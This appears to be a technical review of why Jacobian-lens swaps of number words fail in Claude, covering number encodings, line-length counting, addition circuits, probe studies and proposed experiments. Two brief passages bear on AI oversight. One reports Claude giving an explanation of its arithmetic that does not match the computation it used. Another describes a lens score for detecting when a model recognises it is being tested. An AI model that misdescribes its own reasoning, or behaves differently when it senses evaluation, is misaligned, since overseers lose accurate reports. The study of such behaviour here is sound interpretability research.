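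Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that a hidden state can carry more information about a category than about its individual members. They gave Claude lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals, and checked which list words reached the top 25 of the J-lens in at least one layer of the range where it works. Nearly all of them did so within the first few words of the list, including words Claude had not read yet. If number words behave the same way, " seven" and " three" would have similar projections after either word. But countries are also a category, and their swaps worked. Applying the formula to the swap experiment would require the difference between the source and target projections, and the team reported only the source's loading.

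No one seems to have published the cosines between J-lens vectors for number tokens. The nearest measurement is in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), which used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the unembedding matrices of three open models. For each direction, Miyashita averaged the cosines between the unembedding rows of the twenty highest-scoring tokens. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the top twenty tokens for one direction were all numeric, and their average cosine was 0.28. The average over the model's top 30 directions was 0.14, and the highest value was 0.30, for punctuation and common function words.

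A cosine of 0.28 is close to the bottom row of the table and far from the 0.8 in the top row. But these twenty tokens all score highly along the same direction, so they are probably more alike than typical number tokens. They also seem to be numerals, while the failed swaps used words.

Rows of the unembedding matrix also leave out the weights that a model's final normalisation step applies to each coordinate before multiplying by this matrix. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) includes these weights in each token's vector before computing its lens vector. The weights can differ greatly within one model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports stored weights from about −1.10 to 81.50 in a Gemma 2 model, which adds one to each weight before using it. In an invented example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1)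 are perpendicular, but multiplying the second coordinate by 80 gives (1, 80) and (1, −80), which point in almost opposite directions. The J-lens then applies the averaged Jacobian, which changes the angles again at every layer. Miyashita's figure is therefore a poor guide to the value of ρ in a J-lens swap.

The equal-length assumption is also an idealisation. In GPT-2, tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer unembedding vectors, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). When the lengths differ, the swap is not an exact reflection. For example, if v_s and v_t are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 1.5, the swap turns a source part of length 0.2 into a target part of length 0.3.

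### Codes on circles

Many open models encode numbers partly as positions on circles, as in the helix described earlier. Suppose a model stores 7 on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and that a readout compares this position with the position of every candidate number n, giving each circle equal weight:

score(n) = cos(2π(n − 7)/2) + cos(2π(n − 7)/5) + cos(2π(n − 7)/10)

The right answer, 7, scores 3, because each cosine is 1. The table gives the scores of some other candidates, with and without a fourth circle of period 100:

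| Candidate | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | With period 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 17 | 3 | 3.81 |
| 27 | 3 | 3.31 |
| 5 or 9 | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| 6 or 8 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 4 or 10 | −2.12 | −1.14 |

With three circles, 7 ties with every other number that ends in 7. The fourth circle breaks the tie with 17, but only by 0.19, so a little noise could put 17 first. GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 fit this pattern. The neighbours 6 and 8 score lower than 5 and 9 because the period-2 circle separates odd numbers from even ones. A researcher who expects near misses to cluster around the right number might see 7, 17 and 97 at the top of a list and dismiss them as noise. That would be a mild measurement artefact, since 7 still comes first.

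Swaps could still work with a circular code. If the lens vectors for " seven" and " three" used the same circles as the hidden state, they would have equal lengths, and the reflection would move the hidden state exactly from one number's position to the other's.

The number becomes invisible if the hidden state and the tokens use different planes. The smallest example needs only four coordinates and a circle of period 10. Let the hidden state store 7 in the first two coordinates, as (−0.31, −0.95, 0, 0), and let the vector for each number token n use the other two:

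v_n = (0, 0, cos 36n°, sin 36n°)

The inner product is zero for every n, so 7 scores no higher than any other number. Swapping the projections onto two number tokens changes nothing, because both are zero. The projection misses the 7 only because of a format mismatch. A probe trained on the first two coordinates would find an angle of 252° and divide by 36° to get 7, and a later layer of the model could do the same.

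The number can disappear from the list even if the planes are not completely separate. A tilt that shrinks every number's score to a tenth would keep the numbers in the same order relative to each other, but unrelated tokens could then outrank them.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports a similar result for function vectors. These directions can steer a model to perform a task, such as giving a synonym, even though the logit lens cannot decode them. Function vectors represent tasks, however, so numbers might behave differently.

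Published evidence suggests that the directions a model uses for numbers are not completely separate from the lens vectors of number tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues projected transcoder features for two-digit addition onto the number tokens from 000 to 999, some of the patterns repeated at regular intervals. One feature became active when both addends were in certain ranges, mostly from 25 to 40 modulo 50, and it promoted tokens near the corresponding sum, also modulo 50. Such a pattern can appear only if the lens vectors of number tokens share some periodic structure with the directions that the feature reads and writes. The sums were written in numerals, and no one seems to have made the same comparison for number words.

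In the example with four coordinates, the logit lens can miss a number that the J-lens finds. Suppose a later layer always copies the first two coordinates into the other two. The logit lens would still miss the 7 because it doesn't account for later layers. The J-lens would find it because its Jacobian includes the copying. The J-lens would miss the 7 only if the connection between the stored number and the output token varied with the context.

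### Averages that cancel

In addition, the connection does vary with the context. If a model adds by rotation, as Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J does, the effect of one addend depends on the other. Let x be the point for 7 on the period-10 circle, let b be the other addend, and let R(b) be a rotation by 36° times b. A simplified model of the calculation is:

y = R(b)x

Here y is the point that later layers turn into scores for the answer's last digit. In a single prompt, the Jacobian of y with respect to x is R(b), which leaves x where it is when b is 0 and turns it halfway round the circle when b is 5. Across prompts in which b takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often, the rotations cancel and the averaged Jacobian is zero. The lens would therefore show no effect of x on the output, although x helps determine the answer in every one of those prompts.

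Some digits are more common than others in real text, so the cancellation would be partial, and it would affect some circles more than others. On the period-100 circle, adding a number from 0 to 9 turns the point by at most 32.4°, and averaging keeps about 98% of the effect. An averaged lens might therefore recover the rough size of an addend but lose its last digit. These predictions come from a simplified mathematical model, and nobody seems to have tested them on a real lens.

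In this model, averaging the lens over arithmetic problems instead of ordinary text wouldn't make the addend visible. For the prompt 7 + 5, the Jacobian R(5) takes the point for 7 to the point for 2, the last digit of 12, so a lens fitted to this prompt alone would read the stored 7 as 2. A lens fitted to "the number after seven" would read it as "eight". The stored number makes the model more likely to output the result, and only prompts that call for the number itself connect it to the token "seven". If a model stores addends like this, better measurement along token directions would not reveal them, because they are stored in a different format.

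Averaging could also produce a measurement artefact if the corpus contains too few relevant contexts. Calculations with number words are probably rare in the pretraining-like text behind Claude's lens. If one position in 200 involved such a calculation (an invented figure), those positions would have a combined weight of 0.5% in the average. Adding more passages from the same mix of text would reduce the noise but not change that weight.

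Gurnee and colleagues tested several variants of the averaging. Replacing the standard mean across prompts with the median, which largely ignores effects that occur in only a few contexts, made the lens slightly worse at recovering intermediate concepts. Restricting the kind of text and leaving out certain positions brought no meaningful improvement, but they do not describe a lens averaged over arithmetic. Holding the attention pattern fixed while taking the derivatives sometimes gave directions with stronger effects on the output. They do not report whether any variant improved the number-word swaps.

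The standard J-lens recovers intermediate results such as 21 and 42, so averaging over ordinary text doesn't spoil number vectors in general, and any loss must be more selective. The rotation model predicts a loss that affects numbers held for a later operation. That would fit the failed swaps of 4 and 17 in Claude's sum, but it fits less well with the "seventeen" that appeared in the attribution graph for the same sum.

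### Layers that the lens reads poorly

Vocabulary projections work badly in early layers, where a number may have much of its effect. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the logit lens to study how models choose between scripts, but only in the last ten layers, because the readings can be poorly calibrated earlier on.

The J-lens has a similar limit in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it shows little before about 38% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens vectors in these early layers occupy only a small subspace of the residual stream. The vectors for similar tokens are therefore likely to be closer together there, which would make " seven" and " three" harder to tell apart. This is an inference from the size of the subspace, since the team didn't report cosines between particular tokens.

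Even where the lens begins to work, its vectors may be imprecise. Gurnee and colleagues compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into many separate directions. In the first layers of the readable range, the next MLP amplified the most token-like of these features more strongly than the J-lens vectors. The team concludes that such features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because they don't have to correspond to a single token. If number words depend on similar directions, the weak result comes partly from a mismatch between those directions and the lens's vectors. The team compared features of all kinds and reported no separate figure for numbers.

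A model may also copy a number to another position before the lens can read it. GPT-J copies addends to the last token mostly between 32% and 50% of its depth. If Claude copied numbers at the same relative depths, some of the copying would happen before the lens became readable, and a swap at the number's original position would come too late to affect what had already been copied. GPT-J is a much smaller and older model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

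Whether this is a measurement artefact depends on what the early layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may hold content the model could put into words, but in a form the averaged Jacobian fails to resolve, or that the content may not have formed yet. Only the first would be an artefact, and their analysis of how similar the layers are does not settle which is true. Small models could be a poor place to look for an answer. In *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens also lost the next-token test at 22 of 23 layers in the larger GPT-2 medium, and more data did not help.

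Early reading would also have to affect number words more than countries, because the country swaps succeeded. Nobody appears to have traced number words through the layers, as Zahedi and colleagues did with other words in Gemma. So it is unknown whether "seven" becomes readable almost at once, like a country's name, or too late for a swap to work, like "comfortable".

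## Number processing that bypasses token directions

The clearest sign that Claude can process numbers separately from token directions is that it uses the length of a line of text while no number token appears in the lens. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that continues them has to detect when a line is nearly full. The text doesn't state the line's length, so the model has to compute it from the lengths of the words.

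### One count in three tasks

In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same wrapped passage with one of three instructions: continue the passage, say how many characters a line contained, or give only the first letter of that number.

The team marked every position where a two-digit numeral or a number word was among the top three J-lens tokens. They then repeated each run with a lens-coordinate swap that replaced the numbers 40 to 49 with 60 to 69 at every position. The table shows the results for one passage.

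| Task | Positions with number tokens | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right place | Line breaks at the same place |
| Report the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

Across eleven passages, Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Number tokens almost never appeared when it continued the text and appeared most often when it needed the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but did not affect the line breaks. Claude can therefore use a line's length without expressing it in number tokens, and can express it that way when a question requires it.

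The swap formula partly predicts the unchanged line breaks, because the edit is tiny when the hidden state contains almost none of either number along the lens vectors. However, if the line breaks depended on a faint copy of the count along the token directions, the swap would have changed that copy too, and the breaks should have moved. A measurement artefact is therefore an unlikely explanation for this task.

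The first-letter question gives better evidence that Claude uses the token-aligned count than the direct question does. When Claude reports the count, the swapped number is also the answer, so the edit may only change the word Claude is about to write. When Claude gives the first letter, it never outputs a number, so the swap has to change something that a later step uses. But this test is coarse because every number in the sixties starts with S. The direct answer was also slightly off, since an exact replacement of 46 would have produced 66.

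In the Spanish passages described earlier, the lens showed the word "Spanish" even when the task didn't depend on it. In one task, Claude had to say whether a passage changed language partway through. It still detected an inserted French sentence after the team had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. So Claude can do some tasks without using a token-aligned representation, whether one is present, as with the language, or absent, as with the line length.

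Both cases differ somewhat from "seven" in a prompt. A character count never enters the model as a token, but "seven" does, so the model has to move away from the token's own form before it can process the number separately. It might do so for a very familiar relation such as "the number after seven", which could be as automatic as breaking a line. Familiarity alone doesn't explain why the number-word swaps failed, though, because "the capital of France is" must be familiar too, and the country swaps worked.

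Any explanation of those failures must also allow for the number swaps that succeeded here, which show that Claude sometimes reads numbers along the lens vectors of number tokens. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Claude computed the line length itself, while the number words were given to it. The line-length swap also exchanged ten pairs of numbers at once, while each number-word swap exchanged only one pair.

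### How Claude measures a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, explains how a model can use a character count without number tokens. The study examined line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, using ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had adapted to each width and predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

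The researchers computed the average hidden state after the first few layers for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. Using a trained dictionary of directions, the researchers found ten features that are each active along a stretch of the curve. For example, one is active when the line is roughly 35 to 55 characters long, and the next at roughly 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases, so the model distinguishes long lines less finely than short ones.

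The model represents the count along a curve in six dimensions, although a linear probe could predict it with an R² of 0.985. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would use 150 dimensions. Probes on an early layer had a typical error of about five characters, so the representation is still only moderately precise at this stage.

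Several attention heads together compute the count, each making a rough estimate from the number and lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The model also computes the lengths of earlier lines and stores them at the line-break tokens.

It then has to compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. As a simplified picture, place a count of i characters on a circle at angle iφ and a width of k characters at angle kφ. If a head turns the count by a further εφ before taking the inner product, the score is:

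score(i, k) = cos((i + ε − k)φ)

The head responds most strongly when k − i = ε, where k is the line width and i is the number of characters so far, so that ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the response peaks at 45 characters when the width is 50, and at 75 when it is 80. If the numbers were represented along a straight line, a comparable operation would multiply them, and the result would keep growing without a peak near the margin.

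The first such head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes these cases. At about 90% of the model's depth, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary between cases where the word fits and cases where it does not then predicts line breaks fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

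Interventions support this account. In one example, the line had 42 characters and no room for the next word, "aluminum". Replacing the six-dimensional part of the early hidden states with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting the six directions mainly hurt predictions where the next token was a line break.

None of these steps requires a token such as "42". Attention heads read the count from the curve and pass on the number of characters remaining. This is consistent with separate processing, but also with format mismatch, because the hidden state holds the count in a form that doesn't match number tokens. Testing whether other tasks can use the same curve would better distinguish the two explanations.

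Explicit judgements of length appear to depend on some of the same heads as the automatic line break. The characters "@@" mark positions in records of code changes, and inserting them into the "aluminum" example diverted the counting heads' attention and disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 character pairs that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. Inserting "@@" also distorted the model's answers when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. The researchers did not trace how a position on the curve becomes a word such as "forty-six".

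Timing may be another reason why the J-lens finds no count during line breaking. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads build the count in the first two layers, and features that detect the approaching margin are present by about a third of the model's depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens only becomes readable at about 38% of the model's depth. If the two models work similarly, the comparison may be largely over by then.

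By then, the model would also need the number of characters left on the line, not the number already used. A line of 46 characters with a 50-character limit has 4 left, and changing the forties to the sixties wouldn't alter a stored 4. The published count of lens positions covered two-digit numerals and number words, so it would have missed a lone "4". The experiment still shows that the line break doesn't depend on a token-aligned character count, but it is weaker evidence that line breaking uses no token-aligned numbers at all.

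Research on open models is less complete. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping setup and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. It also found features that are active over limited ranges of positions, as in Claude. Automatically written descriptions of such features often missed their role in counting, so these descriptions, like the vocabulary lens, can overlook numbers of this kind.

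### Two paths through an addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using properties that no single number token expresses. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used features from a trained approximation of the model's MLPs to trace how it calculates 36 + 59. They found two main parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to an addend near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which promotes a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 helps activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and promotes sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

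Suppressing the approximate features for the addends weakened the estimated sum but did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the "6 + 9" feature, the model's answers spread over a range of about five. The division between the approximate and last-digit paths resembles the slow and fast circles of the helix in GPT-J. However, the features come from a different method, and some of them, such as one for numbers starting with 9, aren't purely periodic.

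When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method didn't match the features that had produced the answer, so a model can calculate with properties of numbers that it doesn't mention in its explanation.

These paths could make an input number hard to swap. Many numbers end in 6, so the direction for "ends in 6" may overlap only modestly with the lens vector for any one of them, such as "36". If a later feature reads the last digit from that direction, swapping "36" for another number along their two lens vectors might leave most of the digit information in place. The effect may be limited, though, because some of the transcoder features described earlier read from directions that lined up with groups of number tokens.

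The addition features serve many tasks, including ones that don't look like arithmetic problems. The "6 + 9" feature was active in tables, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting year of 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998.

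A model can also produce a number for later use. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for the first sum push the model towards saying "9", while other features detect that the calculation isn't finished and use the 9 in the multiplication. So an addition could begin with properties that no single token captures and still produce a result that a vocabulary projection can read. That would fit the earlier example, (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, in which swapping the computed 21 changed the answer but swapping the given 4 or 17 did not.

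### Rankings that a probe can read

Numbers can also be readable in a model's hidden states even when the model fails to use them in its answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked language models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, using questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation.

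The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the hidden state at its last token. The best probe for Mistral 7B had a median relative error of 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. For the number 580, half of the readings would fall between roughly 567 and 593 on the artificial questions, and between roughly 487 and 691 on the papers.

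The more accurate result also depends on a narrow kind of prompt. A probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with an R² of 0.56 or 0.34 depending on which notation it was trained on, while a probe trained on both had an R² above 0.998. The model may therefore encode the two notations in partly different directions, which a probe can combine if it is trained on both.

A second kind of probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. It was right for 93.5% to 98.9% of pairs across seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time after seeing one example, and guessing would give 50%. The table also shows their accuracy after fine-tuning on 8,000 comparisons.

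| Model | Answers after one example | Ranking probe | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

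The gap might arise because the part of the model that chooses an answer doesn't have access to the ranking, or because it has the ranking but fails to turn it into the right output. A general output failure is unlikely, since the model answers questions with matching notation perfectly and those require the same kind of answer. Output could still be harder for some mixed pairs. For example, in a model with one token per digit, both "5.7 × 10²" and "580" start with "5", so the first token of the answer doesn't distinguish them.

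Yuchi and colleagues favour the explanation that the models encode magnitude but do so too late to use it. For numbers in scientific notation, magnitude probes worked best near the top of the network, probably too late to help with the comparison. Probes on the first three layers had low accuracy, but across the seven models it correlated strongly with the accuracy of the answers. This correlation is suggestive, but it rests on only seven models, which also differ in many other ways.

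Part of the gap may come from a position bias that has little to do with numbers. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in its example, and Mistral and one of the DeepSeek models showed weaker versions of this bias. Giving the models up to five examples improved every model's answers and removed the bias in Llama 2 and Mistral. Even then, the small models did about as well as chance when the two numbers were within roughly 7% of each other.

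The comparison between probes and answers is also uneven, because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the models had one example in the prompt. The probes also read hidden states from prompts without that example, so their accuracy doesn't show that the ranking was equally clear in the prompts the models answered. Fine-tuning on the same pairs raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, which closes most of the gap with the probes.

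As with sums, a linear probe might do the comparison itself by subtracting one number's logarithm from the other's. To test for this, Yuchi and colleagues trained another probe to estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. In four of the seven models, the ranking probe was much more accurate than this estimate for close pairs, which they take as a sign that these models compare the numbers internally. This is reasonable evidence, but the ranking probe could also have been more accurate because training directly on the ranking helped it find a better direction for close pairs.

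The researchers then fine-tuned the models with an added reward for hidden states from which a probe could read the ranking. This raised average answer accuracy by a further 3.22 percentage points, to 94.8%, though Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Better representations seem to help, but the researchers did not edit the ranking in a hidden state and check whether the answer changed. The models' difficulty using the ranking already in their hidden states looks like the larger problem. The study doesn't show that a separate circuit holds the ranking, and it didn't test whether a vocabulary projection could read it.

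### Maths with J-space removed

If Claude did all of its arithmetic outside J-space, removing the content of J-space should have little effect on maths. The J-lens team tested this across fourteen tasks. At each token position, they deleted the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors, in a narrower or wider band of layers. They left in place the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the edit would disrupt reasoning without directly blocking the output.

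The ablation hurt Claude's performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, substantially more when Claude had to give the answer directly than when it could write out its working. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to the intermediate results, which a model has to keep in its hidden states when it answers directly but can read back from the text when it writes them down. This agrees with the swaps of 21 and 42, and is evidence against the idea that multi-step arithmetic bypasses token directions entirely.

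However, the ablation doesn't show that the missing content is numbers. A word problem also requires the model to track what each quantity refers to and which operation comes next, and the ablation removes words such as "doubled" along with numbers. Direct answers may also be more sensitive to any disturbance, because the model has no chance to correct itself.

When Claude writes out a solution, however, it still has to do each addition or multiplication, and it does so relatively well with much of J-space missing. Small, single-step calculations might therefore run outside J-space. But the ablation doesn't remove likely next tokens, and in a written solution the result of each step is usually one of them. For example, the ablation removes 21 when Claude is silently working towards 49, but may not remove it when Claude is about to write "21".

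Deleting content and swapping it can also give different results. Claude's accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed even under the heaviest ablation, but swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital it named. A model with a second route to the answer could answer correctly without the token-aligned copy, yet name the wrong capital when that copy contains the wrong country. Similarly, a model that can still do arithmetic after the ablation might use number tokens when they are available.

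## Experiments that separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results when someone edits a number inside a model, and tools already exist to test this on an open model. In *jspace lenses*, the Hugging Face user solarkyle published fitted J-lenses for five open models, including Qwen 3.6 27B and several versions of Google's Gemma 4. The Qwen lens averages over 100 passages, four times as many as Nanda and his colleagues used when they failed to replicate the arithmetic result on that model. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a browser tool, shows logit-lens and J-lens readings side by side and can perform the lens-coordinate swap.

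### A fair comparison

The original experiment used four number words and four months. The words "one" to "twelve" and all twelve months would make a better comparison. Both sets have a fixed order, so "The number after seven is" and "The month after July is" require the same kind of step. Each relation would then give 12 × 11 = 132 ordered swaps per category instead of 12. The new experiment should also include country swaps to show that swapping works on the chosen model.

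An edit can only work in layers where the model still uses the number at the edited position. To find those layers, one can save the hidden state at "three" in every layer of "The number after three is" and paste it over the hidden state at "seven" in "The number after seven is", one layer at a time. This copies everything the model holds at that position, in whatever format, so if it fails to change "eight" to "four" at some layer, a narrower edit there will probably fail too. Zahedi and colleagues compared full copies with narrower edits in this way to show that Gemma relied on words the J-lens missed. If the copy works only in layers that the J-lens can't read, a failed lens swap is weak evidence about the number's format, because the swap may have come too late to affect the answer.

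### Repairing the score

If the weak projection is a measurement artefact, a better score should find the number along token directions. One option is to pool forms such as " seven", "Seven" and "7", and measure how much of the hidden state lies in the space their lens vectors span. In the earlier example with four perpendicular vectors and a projection of 0.5 onto each, the pooled score is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, which is the number's full strength rather than the half measured with any single token.

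Larger pools of tokens score higher by chance. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has on average m/d of its squared length in any m dimensions. For four vectors in Gemma-3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, that is 0.16%, or a cosine of about 0.04. This matters if the true loading is small, so each month needs as many tokens as each number.

The next step removes what all numbers have in common. Let h_m be the average hidden state over prompts that contain the number m, let v_n be the lens vector for the number n, and let h̄ and v̄ be the averages over all twelve numbers:

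s(m, n) = ⟨h_m − h̄, v_n − v̄⟩

This gives a 12 by 12 table of scores. If the lens can tell the numbers apart, the highest score in each row should be the one where n equals m. Subtracting v̄ doesn't change the order within a row, because it lowers all twelve scores by the same amount. It matters for cosines, because without it a hidden state that contains only "some number" could have a fairly high cosine with " seven". Ranking numbers only against numbers also makes the comparison with months fair, because guessing would put the right item first one time in twelve, or about 8%, in both categories.

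Months are an imperfect comparison, however, because they are capitalised names, and "March" and "May" are also ordinary words. A third group should therefore contain ordinary words about as common as the number words. Matching the number of dictionary senses would also help, since Zahedi and colleagues found that words with more senses tended to rank lower in the J-lens.

Scores of this kind have worked for other concepts. To detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the lens's log-probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the readable layers. This score agreed fairly well with a more resource-intensive method (AUC 0.853). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also pools tokens into groups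 and subtracts a control group. It uses the same range of layers as the Claude experiments, 38% to 92% of the model's depth, instead of choosing the range that suits its own data. A number experiment should also fix its layers and token lists in advance, because with dozens of layers and several written forms to choose from, some combination will look good by chance.

A better reading alone doesn't establish a measurement artefact. If the model uses a different code for quantity, with only a faint copy of the number along the token directions, that copy could still rank the right number first once the researcher has removed all the competing words and subtracted the averages. The researcher should therefore test the pooled score with a pooled swap, which exchanges every form of "seven" for the matching form of "three". The swap should change the answer if there is a measurement artefact,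 but mostly fail if the cause is a format mismatch or separate processing, however good the ranking looks.

Researchers have run parts of this test. Brauer and colleagues ranked number tokens only against one another, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped ten pairs of numbers together in the character-count experiment. No one seems to have published a pooled comparison of number words with months.

### Splitting a number into two parts

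The pooled score still depends on the researcher's list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues developed a test that doesn't need this list. They start from a concept's whole representation and check which part of it the model uses.

In the version for verbal report, they took the hidden state just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. A greedy search then built the non-negative sum of 16 J-lens vectors that came closest to the result. This sum, j, is the J-space part of the concept vector, a, and r is the remainder:

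a = j + r

The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Length scales with the square root of variance, so the J-space part is roughly a quarter as long as the remainder. Edits at natural size would favour the remainder because it is longer, so the team scaled all the edits to the same size. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category and then name it, swapped in a different item by editing one part or the other, and checked whether the new item reached the model's top five answers.

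Later layers might read the concept from the remainder and write it back into J-space, in which case the remainder would only seem to work independently. To prevent this, the team held the lens coordinates fixed. They recorded the coordinates on the relevant lens vectors in an unedited run, then restored them at every layer and position of the edited run:

h ← h + V(c_clean − V⁺h)

The columns of V are the lens vectors to be held, and c_clean contains their recorded coordinates. The formula changes only the part of the hidden state in the span of these vectors.

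They repeated the test on 90 two-step questions with an unstated intermediate concept, such as China. This time they computed the concept vector by averaging over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracting the average for all the intermediates. The search used 25 lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of the variance. A trial succeeded only if the answer for the replacement concept became the model's top choice.

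| What the team swapped | Verbal report: new item in the top five | Two-step reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, lens coordinates fixed | 0% | 6% |

For these concepts, the small J-space part accounts for most of the effect. Holding the lens coordinates fixed removes most of the remainder's 28% in two-step reasoning. That edit therefore worked largely by recreating the concept along token directions, which makes the 28% weak evidence for a second code. One limitation is that the equal-size comparison measures each part's effect per unit of length, while a normal run contains much more of the remainder.

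If "seven" behaves like China, the weak projection is probably a measurement artefact. In that case, the J-space part should change the answer even though the single " seven" vector did not, because the search can combine several tokens. If the cause is a format mismatch, the remainder should change the answer instead, even with the lens coordinates fixed. If the cause is separate processing, the remainder should also change the answer, but a vector that works for "the number after" may not work for "twice".

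Numbers need more care than countries. The vector for seven must be averaged over prompts with different answers, such as its double, the number before it and the name for a group of seven musicians. If every answer were the next number, the average would contain a good deal of "eight", and swapping the vector could work by inserting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this on the two-step questions by swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model derives the answer from the intermediate. Nanda reports in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that the two swaps were about equally effective on some Qwen 3.6 27B prompts, so an open model may not pass this check as clearly.

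The other difficulty is choosing which coordinates to hold. With a country, an experimenter can hold "France" and "China" without touching "Beijing". With "the number after three", the answer is another number, and the search may well use " four" to describe three. Holding " four" would then prevent the model from giving the right answer, and a working remainder would look useless. "Twice" is a safer relation because six and fourteen are further from three and seven. The experimenter could also release the coordinates in the last few layers, where the lens mainly shows the word the model is about to write.

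In the closest published test on numbers, researchers patched 21 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.5 using the whole difference between two average hidden states. Splitting that difference into its J-space part and the remainder would take only one more step, but they report no such split for those numbers or for number words.

### Swaps along other directions

A third kind of test looks for the number without using the vocabulary. If a lens swap fails but a swap along some other direction succeeds at the same layers, the number was present and the lens vector did not capture it.

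The helix found in GPT-J and other models offers one set of directions. To change seven into three, one adds the difference between the two positions on the helix:

h′ = h + C[B(3) − B(7)]ᵀ

B(3) − B(7) = [−4, 0, 0, 0, −1.18, 0, 1.90, 0.08, −0.24]

Four of the nine values are the same for three and seven. Both numbers are odd, and because they add up to ten, they are mirror images on the circles with periods of 5 and 10. This pair would leave much of the code untested, so the experiment also needs other pairs, such as seven and four. Helix patching has already worked on numerals in several models. For number words, the researcher would have to refit the matrix C on sentences that contain the words.

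A linear probe can also supply a direction for editing the hidden state, but the direction that best predicts a number is not always the one the model uses to produce it. The probe may rely on coordinates with little noise, even if the number changes them only slightly. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction can then create a state that the model never reaches on its own. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for two numbers is usually safer because it copies a change that occurs in the model.

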